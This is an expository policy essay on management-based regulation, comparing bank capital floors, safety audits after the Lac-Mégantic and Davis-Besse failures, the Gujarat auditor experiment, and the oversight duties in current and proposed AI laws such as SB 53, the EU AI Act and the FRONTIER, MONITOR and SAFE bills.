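None of this shows that regulators should return to fixed weights alone. Basel I's fixed weights let banks take more risk without needing more capital. Fixed weights can also be wrong. Economist Viral Acharya argues that low weights for mortgage securities encouraged banks to buy so many of them that they became a danger to the whole financial system.

The German models' estimates were too low overall, but they were better at predicting which borrowers would default than the models that supervisors had not yet approved. A regulator can use that information about relative risk and still limit how far the models reduce total capital.

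Regulators now have two simple limits on how far a bank's own models can lower its required capital. The leverage ratio requires capital equal to a minimum share of a bank's total exposures, usually 3%, without risk weights. The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, requires a bank that uses models to count total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of what it would have under the standard weights.

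The table applies each rule to a bank with $100 million of company loans that have a standard weight of 100%.

| Rule | Capital required | Maximum leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight of 100% | $8 million | 12.5 times |
| Internal model, average weight of 40% | $3.2 million | 31 times |
| Internal model, average weight of 20% | $1.6 million | 62.5 times |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | $3 million | 33 times |
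| Output floor of 72.5% | $5.8 million | 17 times |

With the floor in place, the bank needs $5.8 million of capital whether its model gives an average weight of 40% or 20%, so it gains nothing from the more optimistic model. The 3% leverage ratio is a much weaker limit because regulators set it so low. It would allow leverage of about 33 times, roughly what Bear Stearns had before it collapsed.

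Simple limits also bring back some of the old distortion. If the leverage ratio determines how much capital a bank needs, a government bond requires as much capital as a risky loan of the same size, so the bank has a reason to choose the loan. The output floor can also make a bank whose loans really are safe hold more capital than its risks justify. Neither limit would have dealt with Silicon Valley Bank's main problem, because neither measures the risk from rising interest rates.

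In supervisory stress tests, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the results affect the banks' capital requirements. Banks cannot lower these estimates by adjusting their own models, but they can choose assets whose risks the test understates. Behn and colleagues therefore doubt that models run by supervisors would solve the problem.

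On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to invite public comment on its stress test models and scenarios every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said the changes would improve accountability and make capital requirements less volatile. With a more open test, outsiders will be able to find errors in the models, but banks will also find it easier to prepare.

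A simple limit is useful if the bank cannot easily influence it and it is strict enough to matter when the bank's model is badly wrong, even if the limit is less accurate than the model. The US meat inspection agency made a similar choice when it kept performance standards alongside plants' own safety plans. Banking has an advantage here because a regulator can measure a bank's total assets far more easily than the chance of a blowout or an explosion.

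### The rules in late 2026

The Basel Committee's current *IRB approach* keeps internal models in the international framework. Countries are adopting the output floor at different speeds. The EU began applying it at 50% in January 2025. Under 2024 legislation, it rises to 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030, with some concessions that last longer. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set its version to start on January 1, 2027, with the full floor from 2030.

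The United States has not finished its Basel III rules. In March 2026, three federal regulators withdrew and replaced a stricter 2023 proposal, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the new proposal had no deadline for banks to comply, which made it hard for their risk teams to get funding to prepare.

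Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified at the start of December that the agency was preparing to complete the rules (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)). A Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), gave the end of the year as the target and said the March proposal would cut banks' capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20%.

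Large American banks already face a stricter floor than the Basel one. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a bank that uses internal models must also meet the minimum capital requirements calculated with the standard risk weights.

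## Auditors, inspectors and compliance on paper

A bank supervisor can eventually compare a model's estimates with later defaults, but a railway inspector assessing the risk of a rare accident has no comparable outcomes to count. The inspector usually starts with the railway's documents, which leaves room for paper compliance, where the documents satisfy the rule but the practice does not.

### Why documents mislead

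Paper compliance can arise without anyone lying, because the firm and the inspector both have a reason to settle for a written procedure. The firm can write it once, in a few weeks, but has to pay for following it on every shift. Reading it takes an inspector an afternoon, but seeing whether the night crew follows it means being on site at 11 p.m., preferably without warning.

Suppose a regulator thinks that 30% of firms have no working safety system. Every firm with a working system has complete documents, but so do 90% of the firms without one. After seeing a firm's complete documents, the regulator should lower the probability that it has no working system from 30% to 28%. Observing a dangerous task during an unannounced inspection is more informative. If firms with a working system always pass that test and the others pass it 40% of the time, a pass alone lowers the probability from 30%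 to 15%.

A firm that fails an audit often responds with a written plan to correct the faults. If the regulator accepts the plan and never returns to check, the firm can again comply on paper without correcting the faults.

Auditors also have a reason not to report too many faults when the firm they audit chooses and pays them, as offshore operators do for SEMS audits. Boeing's authorized representatives have a similar reason.

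### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

Canada had for 12 years required railways to manage their own risks when a runaway oil train killed 47 people and destroyed much of the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on July 6, 2013. The train was carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. It belonged to the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), which had about 170 employees.

According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer, working alone, parked the train for the night on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic, and set seven hand brakes. The rules of the railway, MMA, required at least nine for a train of that length, and a test to confirm that the hand brakes could hold it by themselves. The train stayed still during the test, but the engineer had left the locomotives' air brakes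 on, so the test did not show whether the hand brakes were enough.

The lead locomotive then caught fire. Eight months earlier, MMA had repaired its engine with an epoxy-like material that was too weak for the job. Firefighters put out the fire and shut down the engine, which also stopped the compressor that supplied the air brakes. The air slowly leaked out, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed near the centre of town.

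The safety board calculated that the engineer would have needed between 17 and 26 hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes. MMA's minimum of nine was therefore far too low, and only a proper test could have revealed this. Another MMA train parked about ten miles away that night also had too few hand brakes set, with five when the company's minimum was 11.

### What the railway had on paper

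The federal rules came into force on March 31, 2001. They required every railway to run a safety management system (SMS) with 12 components, including setting safety targets, assessing risks, supervising staff and auditing the system. Railways also had to look for new hazards whenever they changed their operations significantly. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* compares these requirements with what MMA did.

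MMA's manual covered all 12 components and even listed "unintended movements" of trains as a risk. One of the main controls was a programme of unannounced checks, in which supervisors watched employees work and recorded whether they followed the rules.

From 2009 to 2012, MMA recorded 3,789 of these checks, and employees passed about 97% of them. Only 31 concerned the main rule on securing trains. Under the programme, each supervisor was supposed to check that rule at least twice a month, so four supervisors working throughout those years would have made at least 384 checks.

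MMA's supervisors usually counted the hand brakes but seldom watched employees test whether the brakes held, because that meant being there when the train arrived. They had not checked any Canadian employee on that test since 2009. They checked American employees on it twice in 2012, and the employees failed both times. The engineer at Nantes had passed 94 of 97 checks since the start of 2009, but none of them covered the brake test and none took place at Nantes.

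MMA's risk assessment had a similar gap. In July 2012 the railway began using one-person crews on the route to Lac-Mégantic. It had identified 16 risks from the change, but not the risk of one person having to do everything two people had done to secure a train at the end of a shift. The special training for several engineers, including the one at Nantes, was a short briefing in a manager's office. The safety board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

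### What the regulator had checked

Transport Canada, the federal department that regulates railways, reviewed MMA's documents in January 2003 and found them inadequate. One of the gaps was that the railway had no procedure for checking whether it carried out its own corrective actions. MMA sent in a revised system that September. The department's next audit, in 2006, examined the track. The department did not audit how the system worked until March 2010, and both that audit and another in 2012–13 covered only parts of it. The safety board found that MMA had not started to put the system into practice until 2010.

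Over 12 years, Transport Canada's Quebec office did only three audits of whether safety management systems were effective at the four regional railways it was responsible for. Two of the three were at the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), more than at the other three railways combined.

Its ordinary inspectors had also found the kind of fault that led to the disaster. In 2009 they cited a history of badly secured equipment going back to 2005, when they had found improperly secured cars at Nantes itself. In October 2011 they found 26 cars in another yard without proper hand brakes. In May 2012 they noted that a crew had left equipment without testing whether the brakes held.

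The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also reports that such findings had few consequences. After an audit, the railway had to submit a plan for correcting the faults, and the department closed its findings once it considered the plan acceptable. Under its enforcement policy, it could prosecute a railway for breaking the SMS regulations but not for deficiencies in a system the railway had implemented. If a deficiency was serious, the minister could order the railway to correct it. Many inspectors in Quebec believed they could do little about a railway that ignored its own procedures. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the expected penalty for not carrying out a plan was therefore close to zero.

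The neglect extended well beyond Quebec. Canada's Auditor General reported in November 2013 that Transport Canada had aimed to audit each federal railway every three years but had done only 26% of those audits. There were 31 federal railways, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *PACP Committee Report*, so the target required only about ten audits a year. The department almost never checked whether railways had carried out their corrective plans. About two-thirds of its managers and a third of its inspectors had not taken the available courses on auditing and safety management.

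An expert panel had already warned in 2007 that Transport Canada seemed to consider a railway compliant if it could show that the required processes existed. Seven years later the safety board's chair, Wendy Tadros, made almost the same criticism, saying that the department had checked that railways had a system but "not how they were using it" (AJOT, *Canada didn't audit railway adequately before disaster*).

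Lac-Mégantic is stronger evidence against management-based regulation than Deepwater Horizon, because the law required MMA to have a safety management system. But it is weak evidence for replacing such rules with prescriptive ones, because Transport Canada was failing to enforce both kinds. The rule requiring a brake test was specific, and crews kept breaking it after inspectors had caught violations.

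### What changed in Canada

Transport Canada prohibited one-person crews on trains carrying dangerous goods, and the industry's rules on securing trains became stricter. The safety board recommended physical defences against runaways, which would work even if an engineer set too few brakes. Two months before the disaster, an amendment to the railway safety law had allowed for fines, operating certificates and better regulations on safety management systems.

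In August 2014 the board also recommended that Transport Canada make sure that safety management systems work, not just that they exist. This has proved harder. According to HSToday, a later audit found that the department was doing more inspections and more audits of the railways' safety management systems but had still not assessed whether those systems were effective, despite 14 years of reports recommending that it do so.

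### An experiment with auditors' pay

Economists have tested different ways of auditing factory pollution in an experiment, which nobody has done for railways. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution board. Gujarat already had safeguards against dishonest audits. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing a false report.

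Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 rupees that other plants reported paying on average.
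- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old arrangement, auditors often charged less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, which suggests that some never took them. Under the new one, each visit had a 20% chance of being repeated by the engineers, so an auditor who invented readings on ten visits had only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none would be repeated.

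Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors put 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant to be complying.

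The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more honestly on the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, as auditors still placed too many readings just under the limit.

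Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the pollution board's penalties explain this pattern. The board threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was slightly over. Accurate reports seem to have changed what plants did only where a serious penalty was likely.

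The evidence that pollution fell is less robust than the evidence that reports became more honest. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers tentatively estimated that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

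The experiment introduced most of the changes together, so it cannot show which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But without the repeat measurements, auditors would have had no reason to fear being caught, and they might have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately.

How far the result applies to management systems is uncertain. A second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but honest auditors may disagree about whether a hazard analysis is good. Repeat checks would work better for the parts of a system that leave physical traces. MMA's locomotives, for example, recorded data that supervisors could have used to see whether an engineer had tested the brakes properly, but the railway looked at it only after accidents.

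### Peers and resident inspectors

Three common ways to check a firm from outside are hired auditors, inspection by peers, and government inspectors who work on site. The American nuclear industry uses the last two. Proposals for AI law include hired auditors and resident evaluators.

| | Who pays | What the checker sees | What the checker can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | The firm, which usually also chooses the auditor | Records and a sample of sites, usually on arranged visits | Report it, at the risk of losing the client |
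| Peer inspector | The industry, through membership fees | Work in progress, judged against practice at other plants | Embarrass the managers in front of their peers |
| Resident government inspector | The government, which may charge the industry | Daily operation | Call in a regulator that can fine the firm or shut it down |

The owners of America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work and grades the plant, and INPO shares the results with the company but not the public.

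Nuclear plant owners have a reason to take peer inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) seriously, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk. Peers also know the work better than most government inspectors. But INPO cannot fine a plant or close it. Its secrecy encourages frankness but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the inspections work.

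The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order plants to shut down, and it keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. By 2004, it had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It gave that order in 1987 after discovering control room staff asleep on duty.

Industry fees covered $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget in 2004. But a plant cannot choose its inspector or stop paying because it dislikes a report, so the arrangement is closer to Gujarat's central fund than to an ordinary audit.

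### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel at its Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of steel over at least four years. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, examined why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had missed the cavity.

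Only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick remained at that spot. It was never meant to hold back the pressure and had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

The signs had been there for years. The plant's unexplained leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after FirstEnergy had repaired a faulty valve, though it was still well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but it cleaned boric acid from them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Rust and acid also clogged the filters on the radiation monitors.

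Two government inspectors worked at the plant every day. A FirstEnergy official said that during a shutdown in 2000 he had shown one of them a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor's lid. Neither inspector remembered seeing the photographs, and one said that he would not have thought them important. Both assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had cleaned the lid, but it had not removed all the acid, so it had complied only on paper.

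NRC inspectors were at the plant but did not understand the warning signs. The NRC had been warning the industry about boric acid for years, yet the regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's work during the 2000 shutdown did not know about the warnings. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. From 2000, it also left problems it classed as minor, including leakage below the limit, out of its inspection reports. Staff shortages made matters worse, but GAO was not certain that a full team would have followed up the signs.

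INPO probably did no better. It visits every plant about every two years, so its teams were presumably at Davis-Besse at least once while the acid was eating through the lid.

FirstEnergy found the cavity because of a much narrower demand from the NRC. In August 2001, after another plant discovered dangerous cracks in the same kind of tubes, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled in the spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO's consultants said the risk estimate behind that decision was seriously flawed.

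GAO recommended that the NRC find a way to detect early signs that a plant's operator was becoming less careful. The NRC refused because it thought this would draw it into managing the plants. It also complained that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily a regulator must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. In its reply to GAO's draft, the NRC said GAO had not given a balanced account of the NRC's actions (NRC 2004).

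The NRC was right that it has to rely on operators, since each plant produces several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. But at Davis-Besse the operator's records were wrong about something an inspector could have checked by looking. A regulator that refuses to judge how well a firm manages safety cannot enforce a management-based rule. The NRC did judge FirstEnergy's safety culture before it let Davis-Besse restart in March 2004, and it required an independent assessment every year for five years.

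### Too few inspectors at United Airlines

A 2015 FAA rule also requires US airlines to run safety management systems (SMS). In February 2026, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked the staff and travel money to oversee safety risks in United Airlines' maintenance. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026) adds that the FAA had still not carried out all the recommendations made since 2019 for improving its reviews of airlines' SMS.

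AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reports that a third of the positions in the FAA office that oversees United were vacant and that inspectors had trouble getting important safety data. An article republished by the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the FAA had only two inspectors for an operation that handles more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026. If each worked 220 days a year and inspected only engines, they could spend less than two hours a year on each engine.

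Shepardson reported for Reuters that the FAA sometimes inspected remotely because it had too few inspectors, when it should have postponed the inspection. *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* (Yamat, 2026) describes some of these virtual inspections as improper substitutes for on-site reviews. Remote inspection can work well for records, but for physical work the inspector depends largely on the airline to choose what to show, which is also the weakness of a document review.

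These findings mean that the FAA would have had difficulty telling whether United's maintenance was unsafe. They do not establish that it was, because the inspector general was examining the FAA.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Of the remedies these cases suggest, only changing how auditors are assigned and paid has support from an experiment. Even that experiment covered only two years in one Indian state and involved something auditors could measure. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade, for example if the engineers who repeat the readings began to collude with the auditors. In every existing audit market they knew of, firms hired their own auditors, so a government that copied the scheme would have few other examples to learn from.

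The same study is evidence against relying on milder reforms. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could work for one plant and threatened to revoke dishonest auditors' licences, but nearly a third of the readings still falsely showed compliance.

The case for follow-up inspections to check whether a firm has corrected its faults rests mainly on Lac-Mégantic and common sense. The evidence from Gujarat supports it indirectly, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly those that faced a serious penalty. Hiring more inspectors is a plausible remedy for the FAA's problems with United, but Davis-Besse suggests that inspectors also need to understand what they see.

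Peer inspection is the hardest to judge. America's nuclear plants have had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since INPO began, but the NRC tightened its rules and expanded its resident inspections at around the same time. These changes applied to every plant, so there are no plants without peer inspection for comparison.

Regulators could add random repeat checks to any of the three arrangements, including their own inspections. At Davis-Besse, a second inspector sent to confirm that FirstEnergy had cleaned the reactor lid would not have needed expertise in corrosion to see that the acid was still there.

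## Management duties in AI law

Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers, like railways and offshore operators, to plan for their own risks, while leaving most of the controls to the company. California and the European Union already have such laws, New York's is due to take effect in January 2027, and Congress had three serious proposals in early December 2026. The laws and proposals differ most in who checks the developer's work and whether the government can stop a release.

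### Leashes and guardrails

Cary Coglianese, who co-wrote the standard account of management-based regulation, and the computer scientist Colton Crum have argued for applying it to AI. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares prescriptive rules to roadside barriers, which are useful only if someone knows in advance where the road goes. AI is too varied for that. People use the same language model to write code, summarise documents and do research, models differ in their design and training data, and developers keep changing them.

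A fixed rule, such as a ban on using race as a variable, can go wrong. A model can still discriminate by relying on something correlated with race, such as zip code, and the ban may prevent the developer from finding and correcting this. Performance-based rules work for narrow tasks, since regulators can give an AI braking system the same test as any other braking system. Such rules are much harder to write for a general-purpose model, whose harmful outputs may be too varied to define or monitor.

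Coglianese and Crum would instead put developers on a "leash". A developer would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, monitor it after release and revise its management plan. The law could also require red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Systems that are more dangerous or have a bad record would need stricter oversight, such as more frequent monitoring or a regulator's approval of the plan. Regulators could still write specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

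Management-based regulation of AI works only if people keep supervising the system. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but it could not classify her. Its human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. But the crash also raises doubts about their approach, because the car already had a human supervisor and this did not prevent the death.

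They acknowledge that good results are "never guaranteed", and that without continuing oversight firms may produce their analyses and plans only for show. They support their claim that the approach can work with Bennear's study of toxic chemicals and Minor and Parrett's study of juice, both of which concerned harms frequent enough to be counted.

The argument from variety is most convincing for AI as a whole. Laws on frontier models, the most advanced ones, cover perhaps five to ten American companies, and a regulator could conceivably write separate rules for each. For those companies, the speed of change is the better argument.

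Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, objects that risk management depends on foreseeing the risks. A meat plant can plan for *Salmonella* because the bacterium and the effect of heat on it are well understood. If an AI model acquires an ability nobody expected, the developer's hazard analysis will not cover it.

This is a serious problem for any law that a developer can satisfy with an analysis written before release, but less so for duties to monitor a model in use and report what goes wrong. Coglianese and Crum think management-based regulation may be the only practical option for hidden and poorly defined harms, because it makes firms keep looking for them. Prescriptive rules have the same weakness, since a regulator cannot write a specific rule against a danger it has not imagined. If Howell is right, the stronger alternative is to restrict a model's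 release or use until people understand it better.

### Which developers the law covers

Most proposals for frontier AI have used training compute, the number of operations needed to train a model, to decide which models they cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and later drafts added a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the compute threshold was already becoming a poor guide to danger.

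OpenAI's o1 model, released that autumn, improved largely by using more computing power after training, when it generated answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. The falling price of computing would also have brought more and more ordinary models above the threshold.

Training compute is also difficult to define. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data. The model exceeds the threshold only if the operations used to generate the data count. Two states could decide this differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

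Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers rather than individual models. The law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research, and its duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole. Some risks, such as an insider sabotaging the company's safety-critical systems, are not tied to any one model. Others may first appear during training, before there is a finished product to classify.

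This suits management-based regulation, because management systems belong to companies. But the proposal mainly determines who is regulated, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say it is compatible with either light or strict duties. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some role for rules about models, and California's current law uses both approaches. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

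Any threshold will need revision. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, whereas California requires only an annual reassessment. The group wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

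### What the laws and bills require

A developer that is only required to write a plan can ignore it. If the developer must publish the plan, outsiders can compare it with what the company does, and if it must also follow the plan, a regulator can punish it for failing to do so. Audits and incident reports help the regulator detect violations. Only a power to approve or block releases lets the government act before the public is exposed.

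| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Developer's main duties | Required outside check | Government control over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Law since 2024; the EU has moved to delay these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses | Run a risk management system, keep records, report serious incidents | An independent body for some systems; most developers assess themselves | No approval; authorities can withdraw unsafe systems |
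| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | None routinely, but the Commission can evaluate a model | No approval; the Commission can restrict a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | None | None |
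| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; due to apply from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July, revised in November | Publish reports on models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) for the largest developers | No approval; government could block dangerous models |
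| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | Submit advanced models for evaluation | IVOs | Approval required |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Write a safety framework, report incidents, meet government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary could block release |

The EU's duty for high-risk systems, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, is the most conventional example of management-based regulation. Article 9 of the AI Act calls for a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The developer must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and look for new risks after release. It must also consider how much the people using the system are likely to know. Because Article 9 emphasizes foreseeable risks, it is open to Howell's objection, though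 the duty to look for new risks after release partly answers it. The act combines this duty with prescriptive rules, such as a ban on certain kinds of social scoring.

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate set of duties. All of them must document how they built the model and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, under which they write a safety framework and report to the Commission on each model.

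Safety frameworks are also central to the American laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish them. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it identifies and will address catastrophic risks, and how it uses any outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

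Neither state sets the level of safety that a framework must achieve. Both can punish a developer for breaking its own commitments, which gives the developer a reason to make those commitments vague. A company that promises to delay any model that passes a particular test can be caught breaking the promise, but one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" probably can't. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts the same problem, because a penalty for not carrying out a plan is useless if the firm left the expensive parts out of it. Publishing the frameworks reduces the problem somewhat, since critics can point out that one company's framework is vaguer than another's.

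### Three federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced FRONTIER as a separate bill on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that were stricter for larger developers.

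*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the tiers in the July version. Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company. Very large developers would need an IVO. The maximum penalty was $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

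The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model by weighing the costs and benefits themselves. The government could halt a deployment, but the developer would decide first. The group also disliked the bill's permanent ban on some state AI laws.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three and the closest to pure management-based regulation.

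Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would add a licence that developers must obtain before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. That practice began as a voluntary pre-release review under Executive Order 14409. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards unclear (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

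*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), which assesses a blueprint for similar rules, concludes that an approval requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. An understaffed agency would have to either approve models it had barely examined or delay safe ones.

The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The models would also have to meet government safety standards, much as American meat plants must meet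 performance standards as well as write their own plans.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of the developer's work. The oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so quickly.

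In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups called for compulsory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. FRONTIER would require audits of the largest developers but would not have the government set binding standards. SAFE would have the government set those standards and would use government evaluators instead of private auditors.

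### What frameworks, audits and safety cases can prove

These laws rely on several kinds of document, most of which give more information about the developer's behavior than about its model's.

In a safety framework, a developer states which dangers it will test for, which results would concern it, and what it will do in response. For example, the company might promise that if a model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger protection against theft and misuse. Leading developers published such frameworks before any law required them. Because a framework only describes what the developer promises to do, readers cannot tell from it whether a particular model can help make a weapon.

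An internal audit checks whether the company did what it promised, such as whether staff ran the tests on time, the right executive saw the results and nobody released the model early. An impact assessment records what the developer expects a system to do, who might be harmed and how the developer plans to address that harm. A company can do both honestly and thoroughly even if the model is dangerous in a way the tests did not cover.

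An AI safety case comes closest to providing evidence about the model, because it has to argue that a specific model is acceptably safe in a specific use. A developer might argue that the model is not capable of causing the harm, that safeguards would stop harmful behavior, or that training has made such behavior unlikely. The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but developers can no longer make it once models become capable enough. The other two depend much more on predictions about how the model will behave outside the tests.

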